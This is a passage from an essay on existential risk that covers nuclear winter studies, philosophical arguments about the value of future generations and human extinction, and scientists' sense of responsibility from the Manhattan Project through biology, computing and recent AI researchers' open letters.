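The concentration of nuclear winter research is also a weakness. Jehn notes that a small number of researchers produced most of the studies, many of which use the same underlying data. Critics at Los Alamos think the group around the climate scientist Alan Robock makes overly pessimistic assumptions. Robock's side replies that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check the calculations. The main uncertainty is how well modern cities would burn. Depending on what researchers assume about this, their estimates range from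 nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence at the request of Congress. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), points out that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's arsenals would supply. The committee also thinks a country would more plausibly use about half of its weapons than all of them. It proposes four scenarios for future models, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one.

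The committee ran no models and did not say what any of the four wars would do to the climate. Its review also omits fallout, the mechanism that frightened the signers in 1955, because Congress did not include it in the assignment. The committee traced the chain from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The greatest uncertainties lie near the beginning, in the fires, and at the end, in how ecosystems and people would respond. The members want several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

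In *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the trade publication Exchange Monitor took the study's main message to be that researchers should focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is sensible advice for a government planning for likely wars, but existential-risk researchers study the subject because of the extreme cases, and an unlikely outcome may matter most to them.

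Even so, Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia, assuming that international food trade stopped and people adapted very little. A 2024 study by Morgan Rivers and colleagues assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation, and found that the world might prevent most or even all of the famine deaths. Farmers could move hardier crops to new regions, and other producers could grow seaweed or make protein from microbes. ALLFED works on these foods and has reason to be hopeful about them, but Jehn concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how countries would keep trading after such a war. Crop models are not calibrated for the dim light that would follow, and growing trials are still under way.

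The scientists' movement now uses language close to that of existential-risk studies. At a June 2026 meeting that Pugwash co-organised (Pugwash, *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War*, 2026), participants called nuclear war a "global systems crisis" and discussed frozen ports, medicine shortages and broken supply chains. They also complained that climate change and AI now dominate discussion of existential risk. They could have got the systems language from climate science or disaster research as easily as from existential-risk studies, so the movement and the field seem to have arrived at similar language independently.

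The UN panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, its 21 experts will examine radiation as well as climate, farming, health and the world economy. The UN last attempted a study this broad in 1988.

None of the recent famine estimates amounts to extinction. Even 5 billion deaths would leave roughly 3 billion people alive, many of them in the southern hemisphere or on islands that might still grow food. Many existential-risk researchers therefore think that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about one in a thousand. His figure is a personal judgement rather than a model's output, and it includes the chance of a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

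Public discussion is often less careful about the difference between catastrophe and extinction. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reported that a commission of 37 experts had ranked those two dangers highest among 17 threats to health, and that either could end humanity "as we know it". The commission compared the threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost, which does not distinguish a terrible famine from the end of the species.

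Recovery is the hardest part to assess. Most nuclear-winter simulations cover only the first 15 or 20 years after a war because large climate models take a lot of computing power to run, and by then the survivors would hardly have begun to rebuild.

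## How did the nuclear debate bring in all future generations?

A war that killed everyone would kill only slightly more people than one that killed 99%, but it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, a few philosophers, a journalist and an astronomer argued that losing those generations would be a separate harm, and perhaps a greater one than all the deaths. They disagreed about why, and existential-risk researchers later adopted some of their reasons and made little use of others.

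### Russell, Anders and Jonas

In December 1954 Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril", much of which went into the Russell–Einstein Manifesto the next year. He asked listeners to think of humanity on the scale of geological time. He said humans had existed for a million years at most and had done nearly everything they were proud of in the last 6,000. If they survived, he expected their future achievements to immeasurably exceed those of the past. He made the same appeal at greater length in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). Extinction, as Russell described it, would end human history near its beginning, but he did not say whether the loss lay in happiness, knowledge or something else.

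Günther Anders, a German philosopher living in Vienna, argued in 1956 that the bomb had made the whole human species mortal, as each person already was. People had always known they would die, but they had assumed that others would remember them. After extinction nobody would remember anyone, so in his view the dead would be lost a second time. He also thought that people could now build things whose effects they could neither imagine nor feel, so they had a duty to train their imaginations. Since fallout from weapons tests would harm people born much later, he counted future generations among our neighbours.

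Hans Jonas worked out the duty more fully in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Older systems of ethics assumed that there would always be people, and Jonas thought modern technology had made that assumption unsafe. He accepted that people who don't exist have no rights, so nobody can owe them existence, and he based the duty on humanity itself instead. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility, and he argued that their first responsibility is to ensure that such beings continue to exist and can live a genuinely human life.

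Jonas drew a strict rule about risk from this. People may gamble with their own lives, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, and when forecasts conflict we should give more weight to the bad ones. The duty he describes would be as binding for a small future population as for a vast one. His argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that humans can be responsible to an obligation to keep such beings in existence. Many philosophers deny that such a fact can create an obligation by itself.

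### Schell's second death

Jonathan Schell, a journalist at *The New Yorker*, did more than any other writer to bring future generations into the public debate. The magazine first published his book *The Fate of the Earth*. Schell (1982) asked readers to imagine two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth and may eventually restore the population. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone and does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but the species ends. Schell called this extinction a "second death". The sterilisation case shows that it is a different loss from the deaths of individuals, even though a nuclear extinction would bring both at once.

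Schell saw that it is hard to say who suffers this loss. The living would be dead, and the unborn cannot miss a life they never had, so extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody". We can sympathise with descendants who might run short of oil or food, but extinction would leave no descendants to sympathise with.

Jonathan Schell argued that the living suffer the loss from human extinction before it happens. He took from the philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea of a "common world" of institutions, arts and sciences, which people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. He also quoted Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Much of what people do makes sense only if others will carry it on, so the prospect of extinction damages life now.

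This explains only why it is bad to live under the threat. Schell had another argument for why an extinction that nobody saw coming would be wrong. We judge things useful, just or beautiful by standards that presuppose people, so we can't use them to measure what humanity as a whole is worth. He concluded that no cause could justify ending it. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had written in 1958 that all life might be staked for the sake of a life worth living. Schell replied that humanity, unlike a single person, has no others to sacrifice itself for. Even if everyone alive agreed to die, they would be deciding for later generations who had no say.

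Schell also denied that preventing extinction justifies every means. Governments already excused abuses in the name of national security, and he expected worse if they could claim to be defending human survival. He gave examples from the détente of the 1970s, when Soviet authorities accused their critics of wrecking it and President Nixon invited Americans to accept his violations of the Constitution as a minor sacrifice for peace.

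The least convincing part of the book is its treatment of probability. Schell wrote that the stake was, in human terms, infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people should act as though a nuclear war were certain to end the species. But if any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, there is no benefit in cutting the risk from one in ten to one in a billion. Schell offered the mathematics only as an analogy, but anyone who wants to compare policies must still treat the loss as finite.

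In his essay *Nuclear "War" Is Omnicide*, the American philosopher John Somerville objected to the word "war" because wars leave survivors and sometimes winners, whereas omnicide is the killing of everyone. According to Beard and Torres, in 1983 he founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which also aimed to develop a just social and economic basis for peace. "Omnicide" implies that somebody is to blame, but "extinction" and "existential risk" apply equally well to an asteroid, so a field that studies asteroids had good reason to prefer them. Somerville's word also covers only the people killed, so Schell's sterilisation case would not be omnicide.

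### Counting the people who would never live

In a *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear winter, Carl Sagan (1983) put a finite number on the loss from human extinction. He was answering commentators who said that the death of everyone would be only about ten times worse than several hundred million deaths. Sagan proposed that anyone who had to express extinction as a number should include the people who would never be born.

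His sum assumes a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of 10 million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years. With about 5 billion people alive at any time, that makes

5 billion × 100,000 = 500 trillion people.

A smaller nuclear war might kill 500 million people, while extinction would prevent 500 trillion future people from being born. By this count, extinction is a million times worse. Sagan's opponents had said it was ten times worse.

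Sagan's sum treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a life that ends in a war. This is the most disputed step in the argument, and Sagan did not defend it. He offered the number to people who were already measuring the loss in numbers, then listed other measures, including culture, science, the evolutionary history of the planet and the efforts of our ancestors.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made the comparison that later researchers quote most often. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he set out three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another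 billion. If humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole.

Suppose 10 billion people are alive. In Parfit's comparison, a war that kills 99% of them causes 9.9 billion deaths. Killing the last 1% adds only 0.1 billion deaths, but by Sagan's estimate it also prevents 500 trillion future lives, about 50,000 times the number killed in the 99% war.

Parfit's comparison is strongest if the survivors of the 99% war are likely to recover. If they had only an even chance of rebuilding, and would otherwise die out, that war would already eliminate half of the expected future, or 250 trillion lives, and killing the last 1% would eliminate the other half. The difference between peace and the 99% war would then be almost equal to the difference between the 99% war and extinction. With a lower chance of recovery, the first difference would be greater, as most people suppose.

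Sagan's sum and the 50,000 figure fit the total view, on which extinction is bad because it prevents an enormous amount of well-being. Parfit mentioned utilitarians who would reason this way, but he thought people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress should also agree with him, because humanity may have achieved very little yet of what it could in these areas. He also had serious doubts about the total view, because it implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of the book looking for a theory that avoids it.

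### From future generations to disarmament

The philosopher Jeff McMahan used future generations to argue about policy. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) addressed the old Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red" or dead. He wrote the chapter in spring 1983, before the nuclear-winter findings, for *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Humanity*, edited by Avner Cohen and Steven Lee. Parfit sent him comments, as did Jan Narveson, a philosopher who rejected the chapter's main claim about the unborn.

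McMahan argued that a nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination, mainly because of its effects on later generations. He therefore thought the United States should accept a somewhat higher chance of domination in return for a similar reduction in the chance of war. He concluded that giving up American nuclear weapons and relying on conventional defence would be better than the deterrence policy of the time. But he allowed that a minimal arsenal, kept only to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either.

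He gave no figures for the probabilities, and the conclusion depends on them. If disarmament made Soviet domination nearly certain and war only slightly less likely, the case for disarmament would be much weaker. Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, had argued that when people can rank the probabilities but not measure them, they should choose the policy with the best chance of avoiding any disaster, which he thought was deterrence. McMahan replied that nobody had shown which policy gave the better chance.

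Many people find it natural to object to McMahan's argument about the unborn that people born under Soviet rule would suffer from it, whereas people who are never born suffer nothing, so perhaps we should worry more about Soviet rule. McMahan answered with a point of Parfit's. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed otherwise. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that domination had made them worse off. Any reason to spare future people from Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the world is and not what happens to particular people. McMahan thought that, in impersonal terms, it surely matters more that future generations exist than that they live in freedom, especially since Soviet rule could not be expected to last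 forever.

He then argued that creating a good life benefits the person who lives it. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be nothing but misery, and the best explanation is that doing so would harm that person. If creating someone can harm them, it can also benefit them when their life is good. Since we have some reason to benefit people, we have some reason to create people with good lives.

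McMahan defended the value of creating good lives, but he did not think the number of future lives could fully explain why extinction would be bad. Suppose we could settle a second planet and so double the number of future people. If what matters is benefiting people by creating them, then failing to settle the planet would be about as bad as extinction, since each would deny life to roughly the same number of people. McMahan thought extinction was plainly much worse. Drawing on Schell, he argued that extinction would take much of the meaning out of living people's lives and end the development of human culture, while staying on one planet would do neither.

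He also tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by proposing that the quality of life and the number of lives be treated as separate values. On this view, as life gets worse, ever more lives are needed to make up for any further decline, and below a certain quality no increase in numbers would be enough. He called this the crudest sketch of a solution.

A later argument against deterrence reaches a similar conclusion without relying on extinction. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall accepts for the sake of argument that nuclear weapons make war less likely in any given period. He still expects a catastrophic war over a long enough time, so deterrence makes the present generation safer and leaves a later one to suffer the war. Parfit's point makes it harder to treat this as ordinary unfairness. Most people born long after the war would owe their existence to the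 history that led to it, so it is hard to say that deterrence made them worse off.

### What Bostrom and Ord took, and what they added

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom quotes and builds on Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He had made a related case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but that argument drew more on physics and utilitarian ethics than on nuclear war.

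Bostrom's 2003 paper added space settlement and digital minds. He estimated how many people the energy of the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support if human minds ran on computers, and concluded that every century of delay in settling those galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. He still argued for putting safety before speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of possible future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. By his figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

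McMahan thought that staying on one planet could not be nearly as bad as dying out, and he adjusted his theory to fit. Bostrom, by contrast, counts failing to settle other galaxies as a real loss, and his definition of existential risk also covers permanent stagnation. Schell and Sagan wrote about the end of the species, and neither treated a long, peaceful future on Earth as a failure.

In 2013 Bostrom multiplied these numbers by probabilities. His most cautious figure leaves out space and digital minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, each for about 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, saves 100 million lives on average. Sagan had compared two outcomes of a war, but Bostrom's method puts a value on any small change in the probability of an outcome,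 so researchers can use it to compare work on a pandemic with work on an arsenal.

Toby Ord studied under Parfit at Oxford, and in *The Precipice* (2020) he cites Parfit, Schell and Sagan. He accepts that the size of the future matters enormously, but he also appeals to concern for people alive now and to the duties that come with an inheritance from the past, an idea of Burke's that Schell had also used. He adds that humanity shows a lack of prudence and patience when it gambles with its whole future, and that the loss of humanity would matter even more if the universe has no other intelligent life.

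Ord therefore carries on both Parfit's argument and Schell's. Bostrom's 2013 paper also mentions a duty to preserve what our ancestors handed down, but its argument rests mainly on the calculation. Jonas influenced environmental thinking in Germany much more than he influenced Bostrom's argument, although his rule against gambling with humanity's existence would support many of the same conclusions.

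Readers outside philosophy often find Schell's reasons easier to accept. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* finds something "cold and impersonal" in judging extinction by the well-being of people who would never exist, and turns to Schell for a more personal reason.

### Can anyone lose by not being born?

In papers published in 1967 and 1973, Narveson argued that morality is about how we affect people, and that someone who is never conceived cannot be affected. He summed this up by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This is a form of the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If Narveson is right, Sagan's sum should not include the 500 trillion future people.

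This reply rests on a principle McMahan called the "Complainant Requirement", which holds that an act is wrong only if it is or would be bad for somebody. To refute it, he borrowed another example from Parfit, in which a government can choose a policy that gives living people small benefits but leaves life much poorer, though still worth living, in the distant future. The choice also affects who is born, so the people who live in that poorer future would not have existed under the better policy. They therefore have no complaint, and the living have gained. The Complainant Requirement implies that the government has done nothing wrong, which most people find very hard to believe.

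This is a strong objection to the simple form of Narveson's view, but it does not show that we have a duty to create happy people. In the example, people will exist in the distant future whichever policy the government chooses. The choice affects only who they are and how well they live. Someone could say that we should prefer that any future people live well, and still be neutral about whether there are any.

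If Narveson is right, there are still plenty of reasons to prevent a nuclear war. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths. The living also have children and unfinished work, and Schell's argument about the common world still applies to them, since it concerns damage to people who exist. But the enormous gap that Parfit saw between killing 99% of people and killing everyone disappears, because the last 1% of deaths would matter about as much as any other 1%. A war with survivors could even be worse in one way, because their children might be born into lives of terrible suffering.

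In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only people who will exist whatever we do count morally. He noted that a utilitarian who holds this view should care more about developing technology quickly, because people alive today might live much longer if the right discoveries come before they die. They would still want to avoid a catastrophe that could kill them first.

The philosopher Johann Frick shares Narveson's doubts about a duty to create happy people, but still defends the survival of humanity. *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something valuable is often to preserve it. People who value a language want it to survive, but they need not want as many speakers as possible. In other work Frick compares a person's well-being to a promise. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make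 promises just so that we can keep them. Likewise, we have reason to make sure that anyone we create has a good life, but no reason to create people merely because their lives would be good.

Frick's account solves McMahan's problem of the second planet more simply than McMahan did, because one flourishing planet is enough to preserve humanity. It is also closer to Schell's and Jonas's views than to Bostrom's. But his account gives little help in deciding how much to sacrifice. Preserving humanity is one important aim among others, and it doesn't become a million times more important because the future might hold 500 trillion people.

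### Tiny chances and uncertain futures

Under Bostrom's calculation, almost any chance of saving the future, however small, can outweigh a good deed that is sure to succeed. If there could be 10⁵² future lives, one of his figures for a civilisation of digital minds, then a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of securing them is worth a trillion lives on average. Few people would let a billion people die for that chance. Bostrom discussed this problem in 2009 with a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a philosopher into handing over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

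It is hard to find an acceptable rule for ignoring tiny chances. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examined a series of trades that shows why. In a simple version, you start with a good prize for certain. Someone offers you a 99.9% chance of a prize ten times better, then a chance 0.1% smaller than the last of a prize ten times better again, and so on. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 7,000 of them your chance of getting anything is below one in a thousand. You must either accept every trade, refuse a vastly better prize at some point because of a trivial loss of probability, or give up the idea that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three options are uncomfortable, so the objection counts against more theories than Bostrom's.

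This objection applies less to the nuclear writers, because they thought the danger was large. McMahan described a significant probability of nuclear war within about 30 years and conceded that his argument would be less likely to succeed if the risk under deterrence were very low. Sagan wrote that it is wise to consider the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small". The objection is most serious for projects with a tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival, where nobody can tell one chance in a million from one in a trillion.

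Another recent criticism is that if the danger stays high, humanity can't expect to last the 10 million years that Sagan assumed or the billion that Bostrom did. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century. It can then expect to survive about four more. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one century. If the risk were 1% per century, removing it for one century would also add one century, raising the expectation from 99 to 100. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of these calculations, uses this kind of model to argue that a high and lasting level of risk makes efforts to reduce it in our time less valuable than researchers suppose.

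If humanity lasted four more centuries with 5 billion people alive at a time, Sagan's calculation would give 20 billion future lives. That is 40 times the 500 million deaths in his smaller war, compared with the million times he had calculated. It is also only about twice the 10 billion people in the Parfit example, so the deaths of the living would no longer be negligible by comparison.

Ord can reply that the risk will not stay high. He believes that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, and that it could become much safer afterwards. Parfit expressed a similar hope late in his life. If they are right, getting through the next century or two secures a very long future, and most of Bostrom's conclusion still holds. But the risk would have to fall a long way. To expect to last Sagan's 10 million years at a constant level of risk, humanity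 would need the chance of extinction from all causes to be about one in 100,000 per century. Ord's estimate of the chance that nuclear war alone will cause extinction or a collapse without recovery in the coming century is a hundred times higher.

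## What do scientists owe the world for what they make?

If human extinction would be as great a loss as Schell and Parfit thought, everyone has a reason to prevent it. The atomic scientists believed they had another reason, because they had built the weapon and had known about it before almost anyone else. They disagreed about whether this required them to refuse the work, warn people who did not know the danger, advise the officials who would decide, or stay in the project and try to steer it. Biologists, computer scientists and AI researchers have since claimed the same four duties, but only some of them named the physicists as their example.

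### Chicago and Los Alamos

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the first bomb was nearly ready. In *The Franck Report*, addressed to the Secretary of War, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they felt it their "duty to urge" the government to face the political problems of atomic power, because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and because they had helped to create it. Earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for what others did with their discoveries, but the committee thought nuclear power was far too dangerous for scientists to do the same.

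The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It left open using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. To readers who thought international control was hopeless, it argued that the United States should still delay the start of an arms race, because an early attack would show every other country that the bomb worked.

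Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering memo. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, thinks Compton meant the memo to blunt the report's effect. By then the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic energy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Compton also sat on the committee's panel of four scientists, with Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, recognised an obligation to the nation to help save American lives and could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

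The panel then said that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems, although it had just recommended an attack. The Franck committee had made a similar disclaimer before arguing about policy for many pages. Both groups felt obliged to give their opinion but uneasy about their right to do so. The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Military censors later inked out parts of the Franck Report. They also changed "million" to "thousand" where the report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

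Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, also drew up a petition to President Truman. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* records that his first version, which asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war, gained 59 signatures. He softened it to win more support. He and 69 colleagues signed the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. They accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if Japan refused surrender terms that had been published in detail, but they said that America's lead in atomic power brought "the obligation of restraint".

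In a letter to colleagues at the other wartime laboratories, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard wrote that scientists should put their moral opposition to using the atomic bomb on record, however small their chance of changing the decision. He pointed out that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest could have cost those Germans their lives, while the scientists themselves risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

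Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Szilard may also have underestimated the risk to those who signed. Two later lists in the same government file sort many of the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

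Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, after learning that Germany had no large bomb programme, he asked to leave Los Alamos, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Accounts of his departure often stress a dinner in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he later said in emails to a writer for The New York Review of Books that it was not what finally made him leave.

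In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat also explained why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, from colleagues who wanted to see whether their calculations were right and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others wanted to wait until Japan surrendered, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought all of these people belonged to the minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. According to Byers, the physicist Richard Feynman said in a BBC interview shortly before his death that in the race to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined.

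Rotblat's refusal had no effect on the bomb, and he could not use it to warn anyone. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying. He showed it was false, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came later, through Pugwash. He also switched to medical physics so that he could decide how others would apply his research. Even in 1985, he could not promise that he would act differently in a similar war.

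### Oppenheimer's two remarks

Later scientists have quoted Oppenheimer more than Franck or Rotblat. In a 1947 lecture, which the Bulletin printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), he said that "the physicists have known sin". He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but it had not troubled physicists in the same way. The physics of the bomb came straight from their laboratories and journals, and they had both suggested the weapon and built it. He was describing their guilt, and in that remark he gave no guidance on what a physicist should do next.

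His other famous remark comes from the 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) presents an edited transcript. In October 1949 Oppenheimer had chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. All the members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Truman went ahead anyway, and in 1951 Edward Teller and others found a much better design.

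Oppenheimer told the hearing that the committee would hardly have written in the same tone if it had known about that design. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb. But he and his colleagues had sometimes resisted this temptation. In 1949, his committee argued about the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build one.

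### Biologists and computer scientists

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, soon extended the duty to refuse beyond nuclear physics. When an engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a wartime report, Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". One reason he gave was that the atomic scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He also said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

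Wiener admitted that the engineer could get the report elsewhere, so he was mainly protesting. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he conceded that scientists could not suppress the new automatic machines either. He thought the best they could do was explain the machines to the public and work in fields far from war, such as physiology. Rotblat had reached much the same position when he moved into medicine.

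The biologists went further and stopped some of their own experiments. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The next year, the US government issued guidelines based on their advice.

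The biologists' formal case rested on laboratory hazards, but at least one of them had the bomb in mind. Robert Pollack, whose objections had helped persuade Berg to postpone an early experiment, told *Science* in 1973 that the field was in a "pre-Hiroshima" situation. The organisers probably made agreement easier by keeping biological weapons off the agenda, which limited the meeting to accidents rather than the kind of deliberate use that had worried Franck.

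Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, became uneasy after people confided in ELIZA, his 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, and that "someone else will do it" is no excuse for building systems that do them. The book quotes Wiener, and one of its examples is the use of computers to choose bombing targets in Vietnam. Weizenbaum's views are easier to trace to Wiener, Vietnam and his own childhood than to Los Alamos.

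Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of discussions about nuclear war at a Xerox laboratory in California in 1981. Its best-known campaign opposed President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Members argued that nobody could trust the shield's software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from the government's panel on the shield's computing in 1985 and published his technical reasons. Some colleagues had told him the money would pay for good research even if the shield never worked. He thought it was dishonest to take the money on those terms.

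Parnas both refused and gave a warning that only an expert could give, which Rotblat had not been free to do. The group gave Parnas its first Norbert Wiener Award in 1987, and Weizenbaum received the second. The computer scientists therefore had their own tradition of refusal, and the award that honoured it was named after a man who had cited the physicists.

The physicists are prominent in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause enormous harm with things that could copy themselves. He retold the story of the Manhattan Project, quoted Oppenheimer on sin and proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies. He wanted the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the subject as part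 of its work with Pugwash, and complained that the Pugwash meetings had begun about 15 years too late. Joy kept working on software but said he could imagine feeling obliged to stop one day. Many people discussed the essay, but no research field gave up its work because of it.

### AI researchers

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the site of the biologists' meeting, and produced 23 principles, none of which mentions the physicists. One principle makes designers and builders of advanced AI responsible for helping to shape the moral consequences of its use. Another asks developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but the companies whose leaders had signed them were not bound to follow them.

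At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, why he continued if he expected governments to misuse the technology. According to *The New Yorker*, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in 2023, *The New York Times* reported that he used to answer such questions by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" work, but no longer did.

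Hinton had used someone else's explanation for continuing his work, and he stopped using it when he decided to warn the public. He said he had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. He did not call on everyone else to leave. He was 75 and had already done the work, so his departure had little in common with Rotblat's, and unlike Rotblat he was free to speak afterward.

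In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns and protection from retaliation, in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that the companies had important information about risks that the public lacked, and that confidentiality agreements kept employees from disclosing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had been prepared to lose OpenAI shares he valued at about $1.7 million rather than promise to stop criticising the company. OpenAI later stopped demanding that promise. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI whistleblowers.

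The 2024 letter's argument is close to Szilard's, although it does not mention the atomic scientists. Szilard wrote in 1945 that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because only the scientists could form an opinion.

A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signature list made that day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies endorsed the letter.

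The signers wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to stop. The request does not refer to the physicists, so it only resembles Szilard's petition. It also had much more powerful supporters. Several heads of research signed alongside their staff in 2026, whereas the head of the Chicago laboratory helped to overrule his staff in 1945.

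Some AI workers have tried to refuse particular uses of their work. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signers' position is close to Wiener's, because they objected to possible military uses of AI rather than to building it.

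### Is it better to stay?

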